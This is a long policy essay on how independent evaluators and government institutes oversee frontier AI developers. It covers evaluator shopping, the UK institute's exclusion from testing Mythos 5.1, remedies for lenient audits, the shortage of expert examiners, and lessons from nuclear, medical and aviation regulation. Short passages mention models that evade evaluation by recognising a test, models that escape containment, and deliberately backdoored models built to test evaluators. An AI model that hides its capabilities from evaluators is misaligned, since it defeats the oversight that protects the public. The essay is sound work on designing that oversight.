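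OpenAI's approach does less damage if it works as described, because readers who know about a large cut can be suspicious of what remains. A right to sign off lets a developer block a whole report. Anthropic applies this right to new firms, which have the least power to resist because those hoping for more work have good reason to accept suggested changes. New firms will make mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those mistakes by publishing a reply beside the report.

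None of this proves that any evaluator has been lenient. METR has openly criticised Anthropic's evidence, and Anthropic says that METR will publish the results of the work it is now doing inside the company. The evidence so far shows that developers can shop for lenient evaluators and have an interest in doing so, but it includes nothing about developers comparable to the Countrywide paper.

### Why the British institute did not test Mythos 5.1

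The closest thing to a public accusation of shopping for a lenient evaluator concerns Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) added that similar American organisations did get access.

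Anthropic explained that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. The company had reason to be careful, because in June the government had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect banned foreigners from using them.

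Later reporting supported this explanation. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

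The official's account doesn't quite fit the events of early September. Jones reports that the British institute tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Perhaps the government had made no request about Astra, or OpenAI was less worried about offending the government because its own models had not recently been under an export ban. Anthropic may also have had unreported reasons.

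The restriction was short-lived. The administration withdrew its request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident of testing the latest models but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last. By December AISI had published results from what its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as pre-deployment testing. The results covered a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

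One refusal can't establish that a developer is shopping for a lenient evaluator when a government's wishes explain the refusal about as well. A pattern would be stronger evidence, such as a developer withholding its riskiest models from the strictest institute while sharing safer ones, with no government asking it to. Anthropic later returned to the institute with a newer model in the Mythos line, which counts against shopping. Whatever the motive, Mythos 5.1 missed an independent examination before launch. The episode also shows that a government can remove an overseer as effectively as a developer can.

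### Anthropic's draft bill and markets for private verifiers

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. The evaluators would not need a licence and could certify their own fitness for the job. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the rival FRONTIER Act sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators.

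The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, predicts that auditors under the draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The models of credit ratings partly support this prediction. A developer would be legally required to get an assessment and could choose among many evaluators, and no official standard would rule out a weak assessment. The prediction assumes that developers want only to meet the legal requirement. A developer that also wants to reassure customers or insurers might pay for an evaluator with a good reputation.

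Other parts of the draft would make it harder to correct a lenient assessment. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. The draft would also displace the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, including Illinois's audit requirement. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws would change and suggested later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

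Some proposals would encourage competition between private overseers but add controls. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set required safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Hadfield and Clark saw that regulators might compete on leniency instead. As a safeguard, the government would check whether each regulator achieved the required outcomes, and suspend or withdraw the licences of those that didn't.

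This would work best for harms that happen often, such as biased hiring decisions. Catastrophes are too rare to reveal a bad regulator in time. If a lax regulator's clients had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 95% chance of five years passing without one. The government would therefore have to judge the regulator's work directly, which requires much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

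Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers certified by a licensed private body gain protection from some lawsuits. If the government finds that a body has ignored its clients' failures, it can revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body certified loses the protection. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the penalty may be too large to use. If one body had certified half the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, so officials might prefer a quiet warning.

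### Which remedies fit which form of shopping

**Assignment by a third party** is the most direct way to stop developers from picking their own evaluators. In the example with one strict and one lenient evaluator, random assignment reduces the share of dangerous models with a clean report from 35% to 20%. The gain could grow, because evaluators can be stricter when their next job doesn't depend on pleasing developers. The assigning body should draw only from evaluators with the right expertise. If only two organisations in the world can do a particular test, choosing between them at random won't achieve much.

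Governments have found it hard to adopt assignment schemes. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex financial products. The final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which studied the idea but never created the board. The White House's deadline of 31 December for hiring external AI auditors leaves no time to build an assignment scheme, so developers will almost certainly choose the first round of auditors themselves.

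Pooled fees, which Anthropic would prefer to paying Accenture, break the direct link between a good report and the next payment. But pooling does little if developers still choose who gets the money, since evaluators would need to please them to get work. It also wouldn't help METR, whose problem is access. Evaluators paid from a pool should therefore be assigned to developers and have a right of access that a developer can't withdraw after a bad report.

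**Licensing** can exclude incompetent evaluators, and a government can revoke a licence. But a developer can still choose the most lenient evaluator that meets the licensing standard. The big credit rating agencies had official recognition when they gave top ratings to bad mortgage products, and the Office of Thrift Supervision was lenient even though it was part of the government. A licence is still better than the self-certification in Anthropic's draft, but a regulator should not treat it as proof of strictness.

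**Random re-checks** give an evaluator a reason to be careful even if the developer chose it. If a regulator re-examines one report in five, an evaluator that slants four reports in the developer's favour has a 59% chance of having at least one re-examined. The re-checker must be free to use different tests, because a lenient evaluator may have chosen weak tests and run them correctly. Failing a re-check must also have a consequence, such as a public correction or the loss of a licence. When evaluations rest more on judgment than measurement, re-checks will catch carelessness more reliably than bias.

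The cheapest remedy is for developers to disclose every evaluator they approach, which addresses selective publication. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that evaluators make unrelated errors, missing 20% of dangerous models and objecting to 10% of safe ones. A developer hires three evaluators for each model and publishes one favourable report.

| What the reader knows | Chance that the model is dangerous |
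|---|---|
| At least one of the three approved | 5% |
| All three approved | 0.1% |
| One approved and two objected | 61% |

Without disclosure, readers would see the same favourable report in the last two cases. Disclosure works even if nobody can stop a model, because customers, insurers and officials can draw their own conclusions. It also makes independent evaluators valuable again, since three approvals mean much more when the evaluators don't share blind spots.

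The rule would have to cover evaluators that a developer dropped early. Otherwise a developer could ask five organisations for a preliminary opinion, hire the one with the most favourable view and truthfully name only that one. A 2008 agreement between credit rating agencies and New York's attorney general addressed the same problem. It required the agencies to disclose the mortgage deals that sellers had brought to them for a first review, and to charge for the review even if another agency was hired. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro also favoured upfront fees, together with automatic publication of the rating.

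Medicine offers a simple way to enforce this. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, so that others can notice if a trial with unwelcome results goes unpublished. Evaluators could likewise enter each engagement in a public register on the day they first receive access or confidential material. A developer worried about revealing an unreleased model could use a code name until launch. Evaluators could set this up without a law, but developers would have to agree to it in their contracts.

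None of these measures stops a developer from moving to a lenient jurisdiction, but for now this seems the least pressing form of evaluator shopping in AI. American state laws and the EU's AI Act apply to companies that do business in those markets, so a developer can't escape them by moving its headquarters. To avoid them, it would have to give up the market or delay a release. Moving would become more attractive if one country's approval were enough for the others.

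## Spreading scarce experts across several bodies

Re-checking reports and hiring second evaluators both require people who can examine a frontier model, and few people can. If the pool of experts is fixed, each new body weakens the existing ones by drawing experts away from them, and two weak overseers might protect the public no better than one strong one.

### Splitting one strong team in two

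Suppose a team misses 20% of dangerous models. A government splits it into two separate bodies, and each half misses 30%, because it has less time for each model and has lost some specialists to the other half. By the formula for two overseers, the probability that both halves miss a dangerous model is

P = 0.3² + r × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.09 + 0.21r.

If the halves make unrelated errors, 9% of dangerous models get past both, less than half as many as got past the original team. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 19.5% get past both, so the split barely helps. Above about 0.52, more get through than with the original team.

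The split looks worse when false alarms are counted. If each half objects to 10% of safe models, as the original team did, and their verdicts on those models have a correlation of 0.5, stopping a model when either half objects would stop 14.5% of safe models instead of 10%. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the split stops about 80 extra safe models for each extra dangerous one it catches. Adding a second full-strength team would stop about five extra safe models for each extra dangerous one.

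These results depend heavily on how much worse each half becomes.

| Each half misses | Both miss (unrelated errors) | Both miss (correlation 0.5) | Split does harm above a correlation of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.3% | 15.6% | 0.73 |
| 30% | 9% | 19.5% | 0.52 |
| 35% | 12.3% | 23.6% | 0.34 |
| 40% | 16% | 28% | 0.17 |

A large team with several experts in each subject might fall in the top row. A small team with only one virologist would do worse, because splitting it would leave one half without a virologist.

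### How many people an overseer needs

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine inspection systems, mostly American, including aircraft certification, medical software approval, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and the auditing of company accounts. Public bodies did more of the examining themselves where the risks were severe and poorly understood, the information was sensitive and a few large firms dominated the industry. Stein and colleagues thought that advanced AI would probably need similar public involvement.

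They estimated the staff required by scaling staff numbers at these public bodies to the size of the American AI industry, then about $25 billion a year. They concluded that a public body covering the US or the EU might need hundreds of people for auditing. They also assumed that examining a model for a single threat could take up to 12 people. If each threat needed 12, a body with 100 examiners could look into eight threats at once, and one with 50 could look into four.

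Stein and colleagues called their figures a rough first estimate. An industry's revenue may be a poor guide to how much examination it needs, and this industry has grown a great deal since then. Stein and colleagues also didn't measure how well any of the nine systems worked.

Their breakdown of skills shows that some kinds of examiner are much scarcer than others. Compliance auditors can check a company's risk procedures, and ordinary security professionals can check its defences against theft. Attacking a model to find out whether it will help with a biological weapon takes experts in both biology and machine learning. A second biology team might therefore take people away from the hardest tests, while a second audit of paperwork would not.

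### Is the pool fixed?

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best-staffed government evaluator, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, newly renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has about a sixth of that budget. In May 2026 the think tank IFP estimated CAISSI's funding at roughly $15 million for the fiscal year, including part of a loan from a government technology fund.

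| | American centre's annual budget |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026 | $15 million |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited version of its tasks | $26 million |
| IFP's estimate for all its tasks | $84 million |
| Same share of government spending as Britain's institute | $850 million |

IFP assumed that a technical employee would earn about $195,000 and cost $350,000 with overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the centre spent nothing on computing or outside contracts. Splitting a body of that size in two would leave each half with fewer than two full teams by Stein and colleagues' standard.

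Private evaluators send only small teams into developers, but serving several developers can require many people. If five developers each wanted a METR team like the six-person one at Anthropic, METR would need 30 people for that work alone.

In the short run, the pool looks close to fixed, and the American government has been drawing on its small share of it. The centre's director resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre. A month later, the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Strengthening oversight at the White House may therefore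 have weakened it at the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Two bodies that share staff would probably tend to make the same errors.

The pool of outside examiners can grow over a few years, because overseers can recruit qualified people who work for developers. This may take people from a developer's own safety team. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described an institute with many former OpenAI and Google employees. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there. Some called the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

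Governments are also spending more. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October. The same package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both will presumably want to hire the biologists and security experts that evaluators need, although neither will oversee AI developers. The number of experienced biologists who understand AI cannot double in a year the way a budget can.

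Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a US House committee advanced a bill in June to give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* suggests that securing the centre's future might help it attract talent. This seems right for people who have to give up a much higher salary to work there, and providing that security costs almost nothing.

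### Training more examiners

There is little evidence on whether several bodies train more people than one would. Experienced examiners have to do most of the teaching, so splitting them between two organisations doesn't by itself produce more trainees. Teaching also makes the shortage worse at first. If ten experts each spend a quarter of their time training a newcomer, together they can do only seven and a half people's examining work that year, wherever they work.

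Several bodies could still enlarge the pool of experts by drawing on different funding and recruits. Accenture can hire people who would not apply to a small nonprofit or accept a civil service salary. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an opt-in fee on the AI industry to finance accredited auditors, including new ones. An established body can also help others start. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the next year.

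If the pool of experts eventually doubles, each body can be as strong as the original team. At a correlation of 0.5, the share of dangerous models that get past both would then fall from 19.5% to 12%. A split that achieves nothing at first could therefore become worthwhile, but only if it brings in people whom a single body would not have recruited.

### What automated testing saves

Software already does some of the testing. The New York Times watched four British experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. In 2024, Stein and colleagues still classed this kind of attack as manual work.

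Interpreting the results still takes experts. IFP notes that evaluators have to experiment with the tools and instructions they give a model to find out what it can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check, for example, whether it failed because a question was faulty. If automation removed 60% of the work in each examination, the same people could carry out two and a half times as many. But most of the remaining work would be judgment, and a team with no virologist still couldn't judge a virology result.

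Overseers can also build a test once and share it. In October, the AI company Scale published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with the American centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). IFP expects well-built tests to last for many years. That seems optimistic, because METR's longest tasks could no longer measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably.

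Sharing tests and AI graders saves the most labour, but it also makes overseers' errors more alike. In the split-team example, automation might reduce each half's misses from 30% to 25% while raising the correlation between their misses from 0.3 to 0.7. The share of dangerous models that both halves miss would then rise from 15.3% to 19.4%.

### When each overseer relies on the others

Adding overseers can also make each one work less. Suppose catching a dangerous model is worth 10 points to each of two overseers, whichever of them catches it, and a thorough review always finds the danger but takes effort worth 4 points. A single overseer would do the review. With two, each would prefer the other to do it. If neither knows what the other will do, the stable outcome is for each to review 60% of the time, because reviewing and not reviewing then both yield 6 points on average. This means that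 16% of the time, neither does the review. With five overseers, about 32% of the time nobody does.

Alternatively, one overseer could end up doing every review while the other relies on its work. The public would then pay for two overseers but get the protection of only one. The problem disappears if each overseer earns its 10 points only for dangers that appear in its own report. This is another reason for overseers to record their findings separately before they confer.

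Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, studied a broader version of this problem. In Ting's model, a political leader decides how many agencies should handle the same task. The agencies may have different policy goals from the leader, and they choose which policy to pursue or how much effort to make. Earlier theories had taken the agencies' behaviour as given. Ting found that:

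- Extra agencies can help when the agencies' goals differ from the leader's.
- They help less if even one agency already has goals close to the leader's.
- Several agencies can do worse than one if each leaves the work to the others.
- A second agency may be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from the first.

For AI, this implies that a second evaluator is most useful when the existing one favours the developer, and least useful when it already shares the public's goals. Threatening to replace the existing evaluator would be cheaper than adding a second, but the developer usually chooses the evaluator and would be more likely to drop a strict one than a lazy one.

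### Lessons from nuclear guards

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

An extra component can bring down the whole system. A second engine helps an aircraft if the first one stops, but it might also catch fire. With AI overseers, an extra team might leak test questions into developers' training data, which would spoil the test for every overseer that relies on it.

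**Shirking.** People make less effort when they think someone else will act. Sagan gave examples that included elite military units.

**Overcompensation.** Managers who feel safer take on more dangerous work, so an AI developer might build riskier models because several evaluators will examine them. The effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit of a second full-strength overseer. At a correlation of 0.5, the second overseer reduces the share of dangerous models cleared from 20% to 12%, so the developer would have to produce two-thirds more dangerous models for as many to be cleared as with one overseer.

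Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, accepted the warning but questioned its strength in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004). He pointed out that in Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards would be useless. Bunn instead used a proportional loss, with each extra guard reducing everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if they succeed or fail independently.

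| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even under Sagan's harsh assumption, two guards do better than one. The assumption matters much more for the fourth or fifth guard, and few people propose that many overseers for the same question. The figures in the table would be worse for two overseers that tend to make the same mistakes.

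Bunn also explained why adding guards might make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might fight. An evaluator that fears losing its access might likewise be more willing to object if another evaluator could confirm the danger.

His evidence on hiring is less encouraging. When many sites need guards at once, they compete for the same recruits and may lower their standards, cut training or make existing guards work longer hours. Interviews with guards and other sources suggested that this had happened at some American nuclear plants after regulators ordered tighter security. The White House's 31 December deadline could have a similar effect on AI evaluation, because several developers must hire auditors at about the same time.

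Bunn wanted data from the mock attacks that nuclear plants already staged. AI researchers could run a comparable exercise by training models to have hidden dangerous behaviour, then giving some to one large team of evaluators and others to two small teams. This would show directly whether splitting a team does harm.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's reasoning in a computer simulation and reported support for two of the three mechanisms. In the set-up described in an earlier version of the paper, a site needs ten guards and starts with eight, and managers hire more whenever they think security is too low. Without side effects, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

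| Mechanism added | Result |
|---|---|
| Common failures: more guards means more infiltrators | Security rises, then falls, and further hiring makes it worse |
| Shirking: each guard is 55% as effective when there are twice as many as needed | Wasted effort, but no fall in security unless infiltration is also a problem |
| Overcompensation: managers open more risky facilities | No fall in security by itself, but the site becomes more vulnerable to infiltration |

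Common failures were the only mechanism that made the policy backfire on its own. That result depended on assuming that managers' ability to supervise guards stayed the same as the force grew. When that ability grew too, security reached the desired level. Ghaffarzadegan had no data on real guard forces, so the simulation shows what follows from Sagan's ideas but not how often such failures happen.

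Supervision of AI overseers should therefore expand as their number grows. Someone has to check their security, re-examine some of their reports and notice when one stops working carefully. These checks also need experts, so when more experts become available, some should be assigned to this work before a government adds another overseer.

### Giving each danger to a specialist

A government with too few experts could make one body responsible for each danger. Each body would then need experts only in its own field, such as virologists for biology or hackers for cybersecurity. OpenAI's four assessors already work mostly on different questions.

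Suppose a pool of experts has to examine models for biological and cyber dangers. If two general teams examine everything, each misses 30% of dangerous models, as in the earlier example. If each team takes one danger, it can spend twice as long on it and hire mainly for it, so perhaps it misses only 15%. Specialisation lets through fewer dangerous models if the correlation between the general teams' errors is above about 0.29. It should also cause fewer false alarms, because only one team can object on each question.

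When each team specialises, nobody else is likely to notice its mistakes. Teams can also miss dangers that involve more than one specialty. For example, a model might break into a laboratory's computers to obtain a dangerous DNA sequence, and the cybersecurity and biology teams might each leave that scenario to the other. Specialists can reduce this problem by reading each other's plans before they start, which takes a few days of work.

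A middle course is to specialise in most areas and pay for a second examiner where a missed danger would do the most damage. That second examiner may be hard to find in the same country. IFP expects the American centre to develop tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers with other federal departments that have the relevant expertise. Much of the knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon is secret, so an allied government might have to carry out an independent second examination.

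## Mutual recognition: accepting another overseer's findings

*Mutual recognition* is an agreement by which one overseer accepts another's findings instead of repeating the work. A government that is short of examiners can save their time by making such an agreement with an ally. Regulators already use mutual recognition for medical devices, drug factories, security products and aircraft. It has saved them many inspections, but in some cases it has let one overseer's mistake spread to every country that relied on its findings.

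### Data, laboratories, reports and verdicts

Suppose a British institute has tested whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and a Canadian institute wants to avoid repeating all the work. It could accept any of four things.

| The Canadians accept | The Canadians still have to |
|---|---|
| The competence of the British laboratory | Choose the tests, have the laboratory run them, and judge the results |
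| The raw test data | Analyse the transcripts and scores, and reach a verdict |
| The British report | Check the reasoning, and reach a verdict |
| The British verdict | Do nothing |

How much protection survives depends on where mistakes come from. An overseer can miss a danger because its tests fail to bring the danger out, or because it misreads results that do show the danger. Let e be the probability that the tests fail, and j the probability that the overseer misreads the results when the tests have worked. Its miss rate is then

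m = e + (1 − e)j.

If the Canadians reassess the British data and their misreadings are independent of the British ones, both institutes miss a dangerous model with probability e + (1 − e)j². If they accept the British verdict, the probability stays at m. The table keeps m at 20% and varies how much of it comes from weak tests. It assumes that the two institutes' errors would be independent if the Canadians ran their own tests.

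| Tests fail to bring out the danger | Both miss: separate tests | Both miss: shared data, separate judgments | Missed: shared verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 7.4% | 20% |
| 10% | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 15% | 4% | 15.3% | 20% |

An overseer that accepts another's verdict adds no protection, because it makes no judgment of its own. If it accepts only the test data, it still judges the results itself, which helps most when they are hard to interpret. This helps much less with a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, since its transcripts will look harmless to both overseers. A report is less useful than the data, because the second overseer can question its reasoning but sees only the evidence that the first chose to include.

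### One audit for five medical device regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets a manufacturer undergo one audit of its quality system (its procedures for designing, making and tracking products) for Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) sets out the steps:

1. The five regulators jointly assess private auditing companies. They visit each company's offices, watch its staff carry out audits, and check it again every year.
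2. A manufacturer chooses and pays one of the companies that the regulators have recognised.
3. The company audits the manufacturer every year, grades each fault from 1 to 5, and decides whether to issue a certificate.
4. Each regulator receives the results and makes its own decision.

The scheme has grown from 161 manufacturing sites at the end of 2016 to 7,646 in March 2026, partly because Canada made the audit compulsory from 2019. Ishibashi (2026), in *Using MDSAP in reliance*, told a workshop for regulators and industry about a survey from Japan in which 85% of responding organisations had been able to cut on-site audits, but only 67.5% saw a cost benefit. So at least one in six had fewer audits but noticed no saving.

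A small firm may even pay more. A reader from a 25-person company, commenting below Ramaley (2017), *MDSAP’s Final Pilot Report*, complained of a quote for twice the cost of its usual audit. The inspections it would avoid came only every three or four years, while the single audit is annual. The reader also valued the perspectives that different auditors brought over time. One comment is weak evidence, but Health Canada has recognised that small firms need relief. Its *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Reduction of Audit Times* allows audits up to 35% shorter for a 15-person firm with simple, lower-risk products and a good record.

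The regulators differ in how much they accept. Canada comes close to accepting the auditor's verdict, because a firm needs the certificate before it can license any but the lowest-risk devices. American officials read the report and generally skip their own routine inspection, but still inspect when they suspect a problem. If a firm failed its last Brazilian inspection, Brazil will not use a report on it until it has passed a new inspection. South Korea, an affiliate of the scheme, sends its own inspectors if the audit found one grade 5 fault or two grade 4 faults, according to a Korean official at the same workshop.

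A shared audit report may lack information that some regulators need. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017) describes a trial in which four regulators each read the same 61 audit reports. Only 36 of the reports (59%) could be used by all four to make decisions, short of the 80% target. Three regulators met the target individually, and many of the unusable reports became usable once the auditors supplied more information. The organisers responded by making the report template more specific.

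They had also planned to measure how often the regulators drew the same conclusions from the same report. They dropped that test because each regulator applies different rules and could not be expected to agree. This was reasonable, but it left them without a measure of how much the separate judgments added.

### Inspecting drug factories across the Atlantic

The EU and the United States first agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories in 1998, but never fully carried out the agreement. They tried again in 2017, after much more preparation. From 2014, FDA experts had watched European officials audit the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU. The FDA accepted eight of them, including France and Italy, in November 2017, added others as it finished assessing them, and accepted the last, Slovakia, in July 2019.

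*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) describes what the FDA and EU regulators accept from each other as "factual findings". Each regulator can still decide for itself whether those findings make a factory unacceptable. By December 2019 the FDA had postponed 157 inspections in the EU after reading European inspection reports. In fiscal 2025 it recognised 392 routine foreign inspections, 368 of them at factories in the EU, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. The FDA says this lets it send inspectors to riskier factories elsewhere.

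The regulators mostly share routine work. In the same year the FDA recognised one foreign inspection that had followed a complaint or suspicion, and carried out 28 such inspections of its own in the EU. The 28 include inspections of device makers, which the agreement doesn't cover. According to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), the agreement excludes blood and human tissue, and does not yet cover human vaccines. Both sides may inspect in each other's territory at any time. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in other countries, such as India, but they decide case by case.

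The savings are easier to measure than the effect on safety. A committee of the US National Academies studied recognition agreements around the world at the FDA's request. Abdoo reports that the committee found surprisingly little data on the agreements' successes and problems. The drug agreement therefore shows that regulators can avoid hundreds of inspections, but not whether they miss more bad factories as a result.

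### Security certificates that count only up to a limit

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and network equipment. Its assurance levels run from 1 to 7, and higher levels require a deeper examination. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency (BSI), describes an agreement from 2000 under which member countries recognised each other's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the limit to level 2, except for products tested against requirements that the members had developed together for that type of product.

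If Germany certifies a product at level 5, another member need only accept the parts of the evaluation that level 2 covers. The lower limit makes sense because a deep examination depends more on the laboratory's skill and judgment, which a foreign agency will find harder to verify than a checklist. But atsec (2012), a security testing company, pointed out while members were discussing the change that governments hoping to share costs would get no more than level 2 for many products, even if they needed more.

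Repeating an examination may not help much either. In 2024 the security company NinjaLab revealed a flaw in chips made by Infineon that let an attacker with physical access copy a security key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria. Some products certified in Germany needed new certificates after a software update, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

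Evaluators had about 80 chances to notice the faulty code, because many of the products they evaluated used it. Unlike the evaluators, NinjaLab's researchers found a more open card based on a similar chip, used it to work out how the hidden code operated, and then attacked the real product. Limiting recognition would probably not have exposed the flaw if each country had just repeated the standard evaluation.

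### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

American and European authorities had both approved the aircraft, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that a panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly, and that some of the Boeing employees had faced undue pressure. EASA had not itself reviewed some parts that it considered critical to safety, according to AirlineRatings'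 *European safety agency set to re-certify 737 MAX*.

In effect, a European approval of those parts rested on an American approval, which rested largely on work by the manufacturer. Three organisations had accepted the design, but a mistake at Boeing could pass through all of them. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, later told the European Parliament that since a safety agreement took effect in 2011, Europe had become less and less involved in projects the FAA had approved (AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021). The agreement had not required Europe to stop reviewing such projects.

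EASA banned the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA grounded it. It then insisted on approving every design change itself, reviewed critical systems beyond MCAS, and carried out its own flight tests and simulator sessions. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. EASA reached the same overall conclusion two months later but added some conditions, such as letting pilots silence a false stall warning that might distract them.

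Two months is a reasonable wait for a second examination of an aircraft model that had crashed twice, but EASA could not examine every part of every aircraft that closely. In AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019), Ky said that an agency of 800 people couldn't possibly dissect every software analysis its manufacturers produced, but that it had to see everything critical to safety. That limit is sensible, but it depends on recognising which parts are critical. The panel's findings suggest that the FAA failed to recognise how important MCAS was.

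### How one weak certifier can open a whole market

In the EU, makers of riskier medical devices need a certificate from a *notified body*, usually a private company that a national government has authorised. The manufacturer chooses the notified body, and every EU country recognises its final verdict, so one certificate is enough to sell the device throughout the EU.

TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical gel. Its staff knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had received them.

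TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it. In 2017 the EU's highest court decided that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the rules. A certifier could therefore follow the usual procedure and still miss the fraud, and every country that accepted its certificate would miss it too.

American inspectors did not have to accept PIP's European certificate. They visited its factory in 2000 and found serious faults in how it made implants filled with salt water. They did not discover the fraud in its silicone implants, but their visit produced a warning about the company a decade before the scandal.

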